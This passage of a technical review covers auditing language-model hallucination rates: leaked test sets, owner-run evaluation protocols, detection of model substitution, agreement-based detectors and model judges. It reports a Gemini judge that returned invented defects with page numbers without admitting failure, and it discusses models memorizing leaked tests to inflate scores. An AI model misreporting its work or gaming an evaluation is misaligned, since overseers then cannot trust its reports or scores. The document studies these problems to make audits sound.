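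Liu and colleagues' study is closer to the worked audit because it checked whether cited cases existed and had the right names. The eight models produced over 8,000 citations, but from only 92 prompts, so the citations were far from independent. The researchers also based their prompts on court filings already known to contain invented citations. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

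Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that commercial systems cited. They counted an address as hallucinated if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Rates ranged from 3.0% for a version of Claude with web search to 13.3% for Google's Gemini deep research agent. They describe these rates as lower bounds, but a real page that disappeared before the Wayback Machine archived it would count as hallucinated, which pushes the rates up.

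The interval for the Gemini agent, 12.7% to 13.9%, is probably too narrow. It is as wide as the simple formula gives for 11,309 independent addresses, but the agent supplied about 113 per question, and addresses from the same question may not be independent. *GhostCite* (2026), which tested 13 models on academic references, reports a rate of 50.9% for GPT-5 with a margin of 2.4 points. That margin is four times what the simple formula would give for its 28,366 citations, and about what it would give for 1,700 independent ones.

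In a second experiment, Rao and colleagues counted all addresses that didn't work, whether invented or out of date. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the overall rate was 9.4%, but it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. For GPT-5.1 the result depended on how they treated Reddit, which blocks automated checks and supplied 18% of the model's sources. After checking some of these links by hand, they assumed all of them worked and got a rate of 8.5%. Assuming none worked would have given 26.7%. When an auditor can't label some outputs, reporting both extremes shows readers how much those outputs could change the estimate.

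Court records can't replace a labelled sample for estimating the hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), one public tracker has recorded 2,203 court cases involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The recorded harm is growing, but the increase could come from wider use, better detection or worse models.

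Outside auditors also depend on companies for access. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, turned down three requests from Magesh and colleagues to test AI-Assisted Research and granted access only after the researchers published their first results. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the tests, so the 17% may no longer apply.

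## When the test set has leaked or the owner runs the test

A labeled sample gives a trustworthy hallucination rate only if the model handles the sampled questions as it would handle any others. A model that saw the questions and their answers in training may handle them differently. Some audits also need so many runs and labels that only the model's owner can afford them, and the owner benefits from a good result.

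### What leaked questions do to a score

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, deliberately leaked a test to language models of 34 to 344 million parameters by training them on ordinary text mixed with copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with solutions. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test. With about 100 copies, their scores were nearly perfect. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, the models got at most 0.04% of them right.

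These models were too small to solve such problems, so their high scores came from memory. A larger model's score would mix memory with skill, and an auditor couldn't tell how much came from each. The 100 copies were also a large share of the training text, about 2% for the biggest model. A single copy among trillions of words would probably raise scores much less.

Leaks are common. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites audits that found leakage of 1% to 45% across popular question-answering tests. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes a test whose 753 rows all appeared with their answers in a training corpus.

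Auditors can detect a leak from a model's outputs in favorable cases. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, ask a model to predict selected words of a document, first from the preceding text alone and then with passages from similar documents added. The added passages tend to help the model predict unfamiliar text but disrupt its recall of memorized text. On 11 open models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen collections with an average AUC of 0.952.

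The method did much worse on commercial models. Two Claude models mostly replied conversationally instead of continuing the text, which made their results unreliable. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, older tests scored close to text from 2026. Lau and colleagues add that outputs alone can't prove a developer used particular data. An auditor of a current commercial model therefore usually has to assume that any published test may have leaked.

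### What a leaked sample can still certify

Talwar (2026) works out what an auditor can learn under that assumption in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*. Someone draws n questions at random from D, the distribution of real use, and labels them with the right answers. The developer and the auditor both receive the whole labeled sample. The developer may use it to build any model, and the auditor sees only that model's outputs on the same n questions. The auditor must estimate the model's average score over D from those outputs.

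The theory covers any average of per-question scores between 0 and 1. Talwar's examples include the hallucination rate, which does not penalize answering "don't know".

What the auditor can learn depends on how concentrated the questions are. Let aₜ be the share of use that falls outside the t most common questions. Talwar calls D "amenable" if aₜ approaches 0 as t grows, and proves that the auditor's error can shrink to zero with larger samples if and only if D is amenable.

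Every distribution over written questions is amenable by this definition, because there are only countably many strings. The distribution of a random real number between 0 and 1 is not amenable, because any finite list of numbers has probability zero. For audits of language models, the practical question is how fast aₜ falls.

#### The lower bound

Consider two models that have both memorized the sample and answer all of it correctly. On every other question, the first model is always right and the second is always wrong. The auditor sees identical outputs from the two. If the sampled questions make up 80% of use, the true error rates are 0% and 20%, so any estimate is off by at least 10 percentage points for one of the models. A sample of k examples contains at most k different questions, which gives

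worst-case error ≥ aₖ / 2

Few developers would deliberately build the second model, but the models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on many copies of the leaked problems came close to it. They scored nearly perfectly on those problems and near zero on altered ones. Talwar leaves open whether some restriction on developers that an auditor could verify would allow a better result.

Talwar illustrates concentration with word counts from Reddit, where 3.46 million different words occur 4.2 billion times in total. Suppose an auditor tests whether a text-to-speech model pronounces words correctly, and the developer has seen the test.

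| Most common words tested | Share of use covered | Possible error rate if the model gets them all right | Smallest worst-case error of any estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 75% | 0% to 25% | 12.5 points |
| 10,000 | about 93% | 0% to 7% | 3.5 points |
| 100,000 | about 99% | 0% to 1% | 0.5 points |

Certifying an error rate below 1% therefore takes roughly 100,000 words, even if the model makes no mistakes on them. With fresh words, 299 correct answers would support the same claim at 95% confidence. The leaked test takes more words because a right answer on it is evidence only about that word.

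#### The upper bound

Talwar also gives a procedure that works when a small set of questions makes up most of the use. The auditor splits the sample into two parts and averages the model's scores over the second part. Any question in the second part that didn't also appear in the first counts as an error, whatever the model answered, so memorizing answers to rare questions doesn't improve the model's score.

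Suppose k questions make up all but a share γ of use, and each has one right answer. The estimate is then within 3α + γ of the true score, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, if the sample size is

n = k ln(k/δ)/α + 2(k ln(1 + 1/α) + ln(2/δ))/α²

For k = 1,000, α = 1% and δ = 2.5%, the formula gives about 93 million examples for a margin of 3 points plus γ, whereas about 1,070 fresh labels would give a margin of 3 points. The formula's constants are generous, but Talwar proves that in the worst case the number of examples must grow in proportion to k/α². The number of fresh labels needed grows only as about 1/α².

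The extra factor of k arises because a developer may know better than the auditor how often users ask each question. Two questions may each appear 50 times in the sample even though users ask one more often. A model that gets the more common question wrong then looks the same to the auditor as a model that gets the rarer one wrong. Over many such pairs, the differences in error rate add up. Most of the 93 million examples would be repeats used to measure frequencies, so the auditor wouldn't need a separate label for each.

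Another version of the procedure estimates the concentration from the sample, so the auditor doesn't have to take it on trust. This version gives upper and lower limits that hold with high probability for every D. The limits are far apart if the questions are widely spread.

#### Which audits are concentrated enough?

Talwar's example of an easy case is a chatbot in a transit app. If many riders ask "How much is a monthly pass?", the auditor should include that question even if the answer appears many times in the training data. A correct answer is still correct if the chatbot memorized it, and removing leaked questions would make the test less representative.

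General chatbots are harder to audit. Talwar cites a finding that more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 tasks, as a sign that real use may be more concentrated than it looks. This is weak support for auditing factual accuracy, because questions within one task can have unrelated answers. For example, a model may give one chemist's birthday correctly but make up another's.

An old test may still be good enough for ranking models. According to Talwar, image classifiers scored noticeably lower on a fresh version of a long-used test, but their ranking stayed largely the same. A buyer can therefore learn something from such a test about which of two models is better, but can't rely on it for the actual error rate.

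### Do fresh questions help without answers?

Questions are often easier to collect than reliable answers, so Talwar also considers an auditor who can ask the model new, unlabeled questions. Even then, the audit works only if the labels on the leaked sample determine the right answers to all other questions. Otherwise, two different answer rules fit the labels, and the developer can train the model on either one. The model's answers would be the same whichever rule is true, so asking it more questions can't show whether it is right.

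When the labels do determine the rule, the auditor can use a "self-corrector", an idea from research on testing computer programs. For a given question, a self-corrector asks the model several other questions and works out what answer the model's general rule implies, so it doesn't matter whether the model memorized the original question.

Parity functions are the standard example. Each question is a string of d zeros and ones, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. For two strings x and r, let x + r be the string with a 1 wherever exactly one of them has a 1. Every parity function c satisfies

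c(x) = c(x + r) + c(r), where 1 + 1 = 0

Suppose the secret positions are the first and third. The leaked sample includes the question 0010, whose answer is 1. A model has memorized the sample, but on all other strings it wrongly uses the first and second positions. The auditor picks a random string, such as r = 1100, and asks the model about 1100 and about 0010 + 1100 = 1110. The model answers 0 both times, so its implied answer for 0010 is 0 + 0 = 0, which contradicts the correct answer, 1.

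The auditor repeats this with other random strings and takes the majority answer. When the strings are long, the random ones almost never belong to the leaked sample. Two different parity functions disagree on half of all strings, so the corrected answers contradict about half the leaked labels. The auditor then checks how often the model's direct answers to fresh questions differ from the corrected ones, and adds that share to the share of contradicted labels. Here the direct and corrected answers almost never differ, so the estimated error rate is about 50%, which is correct. Comparing the direct answers with the leaked labels would have given an estimate of 0%.

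This takes d/α² labeled examples and as many fresh questions, up to logarithmic factors. With that many labels, an auditor could often work out the secret positions and grade the fresh answers directly. Talwar replies that finding the rule can be computationally hard when some labels are wrong, while the self-corrector stays fast.

Arithmetic has the necessary structure, because the answer to one sum follows from the answers to others, but few other factual questions do. One person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's, so the leaked labels would have to include every person in the audit, and fresh questions would then add nothing. An auditor with only true examples faces a similar obstacle, because they also need evidence that would identify K.

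An auditor can catch some errors without labels because some facts are partly linked. If a chatbot says that someone was born in 1900, died in 1980 and lived to 70, at least one answer is wrong. But a chatbot that has the wrong birth year and calculates the age from it passes this check. Talwar compares self-correction to shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions, which can expose a model that memorized "the answer is C". Shuffling tests only whether the model knows that one fact. For most factual claims, the auditor still needs labels on fresh questions.

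### Checking the owner's own test

An outside auditor may lack the money or staff to label enough fresh answers. The owner could label them instead, but then the auditor needs a way to catch false reports. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) design protocols for this in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*.

The owner makes a public claim, such as "5% of this model's answers are hallucinated", about a fixed model, a distribution of questions and a labeling rule. The parties also agree on two distances, ε_c and ε_f. The auditor should accept if the true rate is within ε_c of the claim and reject if it is further away than ε_f, in each case with a small chance of error. Between the two, either verdict is allowed. The work depends on the gap between them:

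g = ε_f − ε_c

If ε_c is 1 percentage point and ε_f is 2, then g is 0.01. The auditor should accept the 5% claim if the true rate is between 4% and 6%, and reject it if the rate is below 3% or above 7%.

In the simplest protocol:

1. The auditor draws a random sample of about 1/g² questions, after the owner has fixed the model.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them and reports a label for each output.
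3. The auditor checks that the reported share of hallucinations is close to the claim.
4. The auditor reruns and relabels about 1/g outputs chosen at random, and rejects the claim if a reported label is wrong.

The auditor can check so few outputs because an owner who makes a false claim must report many false labels. Suppose the true rate is 8% and the auditor accepts a reported share of up to 6.5% in step 3. In a sample of this size, the share of hallucinated outputs will be close to 8%, so the owner must report about 1.5% of all outputs as valid when they are hallucinated. An auditor who rechecks 300 outputs at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one of these false labels.

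For g = 0.01, the orders of magnitude are 100 evaluations for the auditor and 10,000 for the owner. At half an hour each, that is 50 hours and 5,000 hours. The actual counts are higher because the formulas include sizable constants. With a 5% chance of error at each of the two sampling stages, they give about 1,200 rechecks and a sample of 295,000. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can improve on these orders of magnitude, since the auditor needs at least on the order of 1/g evaluations and the two parties together need at least on the order of 1/g².

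An owner's help saves many labels when the claimed rate is, for example, 5% or 20%, because the auditor has to measure the rate precisely. It is less useful when the claimed rate is zero, because about 300 fresh labels are then enough to reject rates above 1%.

#### Real and generated questions

Couteau and colleagues distinguish two ways of obtaining questions. With "black-box" access, the auditor can only collect fresh questions from real use, for example by recording conversations. With "gray-box" access, a public program turns any random number into a question, and both parties can run it on numbers of their choice. Both terms describe access to the source of the questions, not to the inside of the model.

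| Work for g = 0.01, up to constants | Questions the auditor must obtain | Auditor's evaluations | Owner's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor alone, real questions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| With the owner, black-box | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| With the owner, gray-box | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

If the test uses real questions, the auditor still has to collect the whole sample, because an owner who supplied the questions could pick easy ones. Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of interaction removes this requirement, except for claimed rates near 0% or 100%. If the test uses a question generator, a short random seed defines the whole sample, so the auditor generates only the questions to be rechecked.

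Several auditors can share one generated sample. The parties fix the model, the generator and the labeling rules, and then derive the seed from a public event that nobody can control, such as a lottery draw. The owner evaluates the sample once, and each auditor rechecks a different random part. The owner must report the labels before learning which outputs each auditor will recheck.

Fixing the model before drawing the sample also prevents leakage, since a developer can't train a model on questions that don't exist yet. But the protocol assumes this order and can't verify it. The theorem doesn't cover an owner who can change the model after seeing the sample.

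#### When the owner and the auditor disagree

Honest people can label the same output differently, so an auditor who rejected the claim at the first mismatch would fail honest owners. Couteau and colleagues therefore give a version that tolerates some mismatches. For yes-or-no labels, it works if g is more than twice κ, the share of outputs on which the two parties would disagree. The auditor's work grows to the order of g/(g − 2κ)².

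For g = 0.01, the parties must disagree on fewer than 0.5% of outputs. If they disagree on 0.4%, the auditor needs about 2,500 evaluations instead of 100, and the owner needs 250,000 instead of 10,000, again up to constants. In the Stanford-led audit of legal research tools, two labelings of the same answers differed about 15% of the time. With that much disagreement, g would have to exceed 30 percentage points, which is too coarse for most purposes. The protocol is better suited to labels that a program can assign, such as whether a cited web address works.

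### What the owner's certificate leaves open

The certificate confirms a number defined by the labeling rule, which may not capture truth. If the rule is a catalog lookup, for example, the protocol certifies only how many references are listed in the catalog. If the parties' labels differ, the certified rate uses the owner's labels.

For generated questions, the certificate applies only to the generator's distribution. If that distribution differs from real use by a total variation distance of τ, which the protocol doesn't measure, the real hallucination rate can differ from the rate on generated questions by up to τ. A gap of 1 point therefore means little if τ could be 5 points. Rates for single topics can shift even more. If a topic makes up 10% of the generated questions, a τ of 1 point can shift its rate by up to 22 points.

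The certificate also does not show that customers receive the audited model. Couteau and colleagues state that any change to the model requires a new certificate, but an owner could pass the audit with one model and deploy a cheaper one.

Outsiders can sometimes detect such a switch. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes a test for providers that claim to serve a particular open model. The auditor runs a copy of that model to measure how unlikely each of the provider's responses is, adjusts for the provider's settings, and counts the responses that remain very unlikely. In 13 of 16 experimental settings, the test had at least a 69% chance, with 200 requests, of detecting that another model wrote 10% of the responses. In another, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, the chance was about zero. The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, which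 owners of closed models don't release.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that checks based only on a model's outputs are often easy to defeat, because similar models behave alike. Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee if the owner cooperates. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a server has to prove that its answer is what a specified model produces for the customer's question. Such proofs could show that each answer came from the audited model, but not whether the answer is true.

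## Screening outputs without labels

Auditors who have thousands of outputs and nobody to label them can still ask the model the same question again and compare its answers, or have another model judge each answer. Both methods give every output a score.

### Measuring agreement

Agreement methods assume that a model that has learned a fact will usually repeat it, while a model that is guessing will often guess differently next time. The auditor does the following:

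1. Put the same prompt to the model several times, often between 5 and 20, with random sampling switched on.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Measure how widely the answers are spread over the groups.
4. Flag the prompt if the spread is above a threshold.

For the second step, researchers usually use a small language model that predicts whether one text implies another. Two answers go in the same group only if each implies the other. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" belong together, but "born in Paris" and "born in France" don't, because only the first implies the second.

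Much of this work builds on two methods. One is SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023. In the version that *Does the Ranking Hold?* tested, the score is the share of extra samples that contradict the model's main answer. If the main answer gives the year 1889 and two of five extra samples give different years, the score is 0.4.

The other method is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, building on earlier work by some of the same researchers. It measures the spread over the groups of meanings:

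SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) log₂ P(Cᵢ)

Here P(Cᵢ) is the probability that an answer falls in group i. For ten answers, the entropy is 0 bits if they all have the same meaning, about 1.5 bits if they split into groups of five, three and two, and about 3.3 bits if they all have different meanings.

Disagreement among a model's answers to the same question doesn't prove that any of them is false. A model asked several times to name a French river might say the Seine, the Loire and the Rhône, and all three answers would be right. Agreement methods work best on questions with one right answer.

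Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, sampled 20 answers per prompt from four models. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers disagree in meaning, detected hallucinations with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.95 on trivia questions and 0.81 to 0.85 on questions about a supplied text. But they counted a prompt as correctly answered only if at least 18 of the 20 answers resembled the reference answer. A prompt that the model got right 15 times out of 20 therefore counted as a hallucination. Because this rule leaves only prompts with consistent answers in the correct group, it makes disagreement look like a better detector of falsehood than it is.

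Results also vary between models. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, semantic entropy was the worst of four methods on one 3-billion-parameter model, with an AUC of 0.691, and the best on another, with 0.892. The two models answered only 12 and 5 of 200 questions correctly, so these figures are imprecise. On a second set of questions, all four methods scored between 0.46 and 0.59, probably because the automatic labeler mislabeled many answers. It marked about 60% of them as correct, although similar models usually get less than 30% right.

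### Repeated errors and varying errors

The table shows three sets of answers. The first is an invented example, and the other two come from *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026).

| Question | Three sampled answers | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra, Canberra, Canberra | Canberra |
| What sport does Masahito Noto play? | baseball, baseball, baseball | football |
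| Who composed "The Mission"? | "various", James Horner, The Doors | Ennio Morricone |

An agreement method flags the third set but scores the first two the same, because it measures how stable an answer is rather than whether it is true.

Darshan and colleagues measured how common the second kind of error is. They asked four models questions from three factual test sets, three times each, and counted a prompt as a hallucination if none of the three responses contained the correct answer. They called an error repeated if at least two of the three responses matched, and varying otherwise. Repeated errors made up 16% to 77% of hallucinations, depending on the model and the test set.

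Disagreement between the answers detected varying errors with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.96. For repeated errors, the AUC was 0.34 to 0.55, which is mostly close to guessing. Values below 0.5 mean that the repeated errors tended to be more stable than the correct answers. This can happen because a prompt counted as correct if one of its three answers was right.

An overall score hides this difference. For a model called LLaDA on trivia questions, 77.4% of hallucinations were repeated errors, with an AUC of 0.506, and the rest were varying errors, with an AUC of 0.963. The overall AUC is the weighted average:

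0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 ≈ 0.61

This detector works very well on less than a quarter of the errors and is useless for the rest, so it looks weak overall.

#### How much of the gap is circular?

Darshan and colleagues point out that their comparison is partly circular. They classed an error as repeated when its answers agreed, then tested whether disagreement could detect it. The measures used to define and score the groups were almost perfectly correlated, so a large gap was bound to appear.

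They therefore kept the groups fixed and tried other detectors:

| What the detector used | AUC for varying errors minus AUC for repeated errors |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between the extracted answers | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| Differences in wording between the full responses | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Differences in meaning between the full responses | 0.08 to 0.26 |
| Signals from single responses, LLaDA | 0.09 to 0.12 |
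| Signals from single responses, Dream | 0.04 to 0.16 |

The gap shrank but stayed positive in every setting, but the detectors in the second and third rows compare the same three responses that defined the groups. For a stricter test, the researchers collected 18 LLaDA responses to each of 150 prompts, using nine to define the groups and the other nine to measure disagreement. A clear gap remained on two test sets, but on the third, PopQA, it was only 0.07 for wording and 0.02 for meaning.

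The single-response signals do not compare answers. They were available only for LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion models, which fill in masked words over many steps instead of writing from left to right. For Dream, the gap was statistically significant on only one test set. With these signals, repeated errors had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.79, so they are harder to detect but still detectable.

The share of repeated errors is less certain than the existence of a gap. When the researchers grouped answers only if each implied the other, the share fell to between 7% and 56%. Some answers counted as repeated errors may not be false. In one example of a repeated hallucination, a model answered three times that it couldn't determine which of several cathedrals the question meant.

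#### Do larger models make fewer repeated errors?

All four models in that study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading chatbots have. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and counted an error as repeated under a stricter definition, only if all 15 random samples had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If this trend continues, agreement methods will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

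On four of the smaller models, semantic entropy had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for repeated ones. Part of this gap is circular too, since errors that don't vary have almost no entropy. But Tan and colleagues found that detectors that don't compare samples, including one based on token probabilities and one based on hidden states, also did worse on repeated errors.

Comparing different models' answers can help find errors that one model repeats. When Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error, the much larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and DeepSeek "Perfect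 Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and an auditor who compared them would have known to check. Comparison can't expose an error that every model has learned from the same sources, and it also flags right answers that the other model gets wrong.

#### Changing the prompt

An auditor can also vary the prompt rather than just repeat it. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, did this with multiple-choice questions, for instance by shuffling the options. On Med-HALT, a medical test, the models' accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point, but they changed their answers to more than half of the questions.

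One question concerned a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B chose different drugs when the order of the answer options changed. A version of the model trained to follow instructions chose tetracycline every time, which has known risks in pregnancy. A method that checks whether repeated answers agree would flag the first model's answers and pass the second's, even though the second model's error is more likely to mislead a doctor who asks twice.

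Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing detectors "detect consistency, not correctness". They also found that models can make very different kinds of errors on two tests even when their accuracy is similar. On Med-HALT most errors were unstable, while on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the models tended to repeat the same wrong answer. This suggests that agreement methods will do worst on popular myths. These experiments used only multiple-choice questions, and the mix of unstable and repeated errors may differ for free-form answers.

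### Answering only when two runs agree

A system can also use disagreement to withhold doubtful answers from users. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If it judged them consistent, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, the system declined to answer.

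The table shows results without and with the filter, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Wrong | Right | Declined | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 71% → 61% | 1% → 30% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 49% → 42% | 7% → 44% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 49% → 36% | 4% → 49% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 37% → 34% | 33% → 46% | 45% → 37% |

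The filter removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and one third for Claude. In the remaining errors, the model judged two answers consistent although the first was wrong. This suggests that repeated errors are also common in models much more capable than those in Darshan and colleagues' study. Claude may have gained less because it declined a third of the questions even without the filter, perhaps including many on which its answers would have varied.

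Every model also gave fewer right answers. Grok gave over a quarter fewer, and Claude about 8% fewer. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the use. A medical service might accept many more refusals if that cut its errors by two thirds, but someone playing a quiz game probably wouldn't.

The filter lowers accuracy scores because declining earns no credit, so Kalai and colleagues repeated the test with penalties for wrong answers and stated the scoring rule in each prompt. When a wrong answer lost as many points as a right answer gained, the filter raised every model's score; GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. At penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the filter, so they would have done better by declining every question, even though the rule was in the prompt.

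### Asking a model to judge

Unlike agreement methods, a model used as a judge can contribute evidence about K, either from its training or from documents that the auditor supplies. But the judge may have learned the same falsehood as the generator, or may know nothing about the subject.

Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, cite a 2024 finding that the order and presentation of answers can sway model judges. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that judges sometimes accept long, wrong answers, even in mathematics.

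A model can struggle to detect its own errors, especially those it repeats. Tan and colleagues asked models whether their answers were true and used the probability of "True" as a score. The score's AUC was 0.67 to 0.85 for varying errors but only 0.53 to 0.75 for repeated ones. A separate judge isn't necessarily reliable either. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked models directly about unsupported claims, the models did poorly, even with the source documents.

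Judges have also missed many errors in long documents. Parekh and colleagues describe two tests from 2025:

- In SPOT, models looked for serious errors in 83 published papers that had led to corrections or retractions. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of a model's reports matched a known error.
- In another test, experts inserted inconsistencies into long technical documents. The best model found 64% of them.

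The 6.1% may understate how useful the reports were. In the second test, reviewers decided that most of the models' extra reports identified real errors already in the papers. An auditor therefore can't dismiss unexpected reports as false alarms without checking them. Newer models may also do better than those of 2025.

#### A judge that invented defects

Parekh and colleagues planted defects in 150 academic papers on supply chains and medicine. Each paper received a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "improvements" changed to "deteriorations") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain"). They then gave Gemini 3.0 Pro links to 60 of the papers and asked it to find the defects.

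| Papers | How the model received them | Planted defects | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One at a time | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 10 | One batch of 7 and one of 3 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 48 | Six batches of 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the third setting, the model returned tables of invented defects, including "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", with page numbers and explanations. It didn't report that it had failed. None of these phrases appeared in any of the papers, but a reader who saw only the tables couldn't have told the invented defects from real findings.

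Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to batch size, but their design gives little support for this. The model found 15 of 21 defects in the batch of 7 papers and at most 2 of 24 in any batch of 8, and one extra paper is unlikely to make so much difference. The total workload may have mattered if the batches shared a conversation. The model may also have failed to open the links, as the researchers acknowledge. They ran each setting only once, with one model on its free tier, so the test shows that a judge can invent findings but not how often or why.

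The test suggests two safeguards. A program can search the document for every phrase that the judge quotes and discard reports of phrases that aren't there. This removes invented defects but doesn't find real ones that the judge missed. An auditor can also plant a few known errors in each batch and reject the judge's results if it finds too few. The planted errors should be plausible. In the first two settings, the model found 9 of 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of 12 reversed claims, which are closer to the errors that a chatbot makes.

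### Tests that promise few false alarms

An auditor can't easily act on a judge's verdict or an agreement score without knowing how often it flags valid outputs. An auditor who has measured a judge's error rates can use them to correct the estimated hallucination rate. Two recent methods instead try to limit false alarms in advance, for example to 10% of valid outputs, but both need labeled data.

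#### Combining several scores

Li and colleagues' method combines several agreement scores. It starts with a calibration set of prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. For each new prompt and each score, the auditor calculates

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts with a score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration prompts)

If 19 of 1,000 calibration prompts score at least as high as the new prompt, p is 20/1,001, or about 0.02. A score this high would be unusual for a prompt that the model answers correctly.

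Using several scores raises the chance of a false alarm, so the thresholds have to be stricter. With four scores and a limit of 10%, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. The full method lowers these thresholds slightly to allow for the finite calibration set. The auditor flags the prompt if any p-value is at or below its threshold. For example, p-values of 0.020, 0.022, 0.30 and 0.40 lead to a flag because the second is below 0.024.

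With a large enough calibration set, the theorem limits false alarms for new prompts like those in the set, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will detect any hallucinations. In the experiments, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, the method detected 82% to 91% of hallucinations on trivia questions and 57% to 71% on questions about a text.

Those figures don't test the guarantee, because Li and colleagues adjusted the threshold to get a false-alarm rate of 10% instead of using the theorem's formula. They also acknowledge that their 1,000 calibration prompts were too few for a strong guarantee. The method needs reference answers to identify the prompts the model gets right, although they describe it as needing no extra resources. They compared the model's answers with the references by word overlap, so the guarantee covers answers that pass that comparison, and those answers may be false.

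#### Comparing patterns of entropy

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, need only one answer per prompt, but they also need its token probabilities. A person or a judge first labels a set of outputs. The researchers collect the entropy of every token in the valid ones and use these values as a reference distribution. Let F₀(h) be the share of reference tokens with an entropy of at most h. The score for a new output is

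√(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(highest entropy))

If an output's mean entropy is higher than 70% of the reference values and its maximum entropy is higher than 99% of them, its score is √(0.70 × 0.99), or about 0.83. A high score suggests hallucination. The researchers tested the method on ten models and eight sets of questions and report that it did about as well as methods that need several samples.

In their theorem, both false alarms and missed hallucinations become exponentially rarer as outputs get longer. The researchers assume that token entropies within an output are independent, though they concede this isn't strictly true. They also assume that hallucinated outputs have a higher mean entropy than valid ones and can reach values that valid ones never do. Invented citations may break this assumption, since Mason and Anand found lower entropy in them than in real ones.

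The guarantee is also weak for short answers. Suppose the auditor measures entropy over the 20 most probable tokens and sets the threshold for mean entropy 0.5 nats above the average for valid outputs. The theorem then limits the false-alarm rate to 0.4% for a 100-token answer, but only to 57% for a ten-token answer, and many factual answers are that short.

Villani and colleagues offer a version without labels, which treats all the calibration outputs as valid. This shifts the reference distribution by at most about the share of hallucinations among those outputs. The shift is small if that share is 2%, but may be large if it is 40%. The auditor therefore has to know beforehand that hallucinations are rare, but audits are often done to find out whether they are.

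#### When the model or the task changes

Both methods compare new outputs with old ones, so their guarantees hold only while valid outputs follow the same distribution as during calibration. Suppose an auditor calibrates a test on everyday questions, where 10% of valid answers exceed the threshold, and then uses it on legal questions, where the model's valid answers vary more. There, 30% of valid answers might exceed the threshold, and the test results would not show that the guarantee had failed.

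Switching models can cause the same problem. Darshan and colleagues compared LLaDA and Dream on 347 prompts that both answered wrongly. On 57% of these prompts, one model repeated the same wrong answer while the other varied its answers. When asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. A test that works well on Dream could therefore miss most of LLaDA's errors.

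Li and colleagues found that adding calibration prompts from another set of questions usually did little harm. But they still included prompts like the test prompts in the mixed set, and they again adjusted the threshold afterward. An auditor should therefore label new calibration data for each model version and each kind of task.

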